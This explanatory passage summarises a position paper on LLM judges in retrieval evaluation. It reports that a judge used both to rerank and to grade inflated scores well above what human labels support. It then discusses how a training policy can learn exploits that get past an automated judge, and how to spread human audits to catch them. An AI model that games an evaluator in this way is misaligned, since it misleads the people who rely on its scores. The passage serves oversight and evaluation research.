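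In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same AI judge both reorders a system's results and grades them. They took systems submitted to a 2024 public retrieval evaluation and used a judge called Umbrela to reorder the documents each system had found. Human assessors confirmed that this improved several systems. But when Umbrela also did the grading, it disagreed with the human assessors about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. It gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while human labels gave them 0.68 to 0.72.

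The human labels thus showed that the improvement was real but that the judge had greatly overstated it. Using the same judge to reorder and to grade is an extreme case, and developers could avoid it by keeping a separate judge for evaluation. Dietz doubts that such safeguards last, since developers can also build ensembles and varied prompts into their systems. Dietz therefore calls for new human judgements of current systems in every round of evaluation. This is a short position paper with no new experiments. How fast a judge becomes unreliable will vary, and in reinforcement learning it can happen within a single run.

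Because the checks have to be repeated, a developer with a fixed number of them should divide them among several audits. A single audit of 600 answers can detect a false-acceptance share as low as 0.5%, but only for the policy that wrote them. Four audits of 150 answers, spread over the training run, can each detect a share as low as 2% and may catch a new exploit while there is still time to stop. The older labels remain useful for testing a new version of the judge, because a wrong dose in an old answer is still wrong, but they can't show what the current policy has learned to get past the judge.
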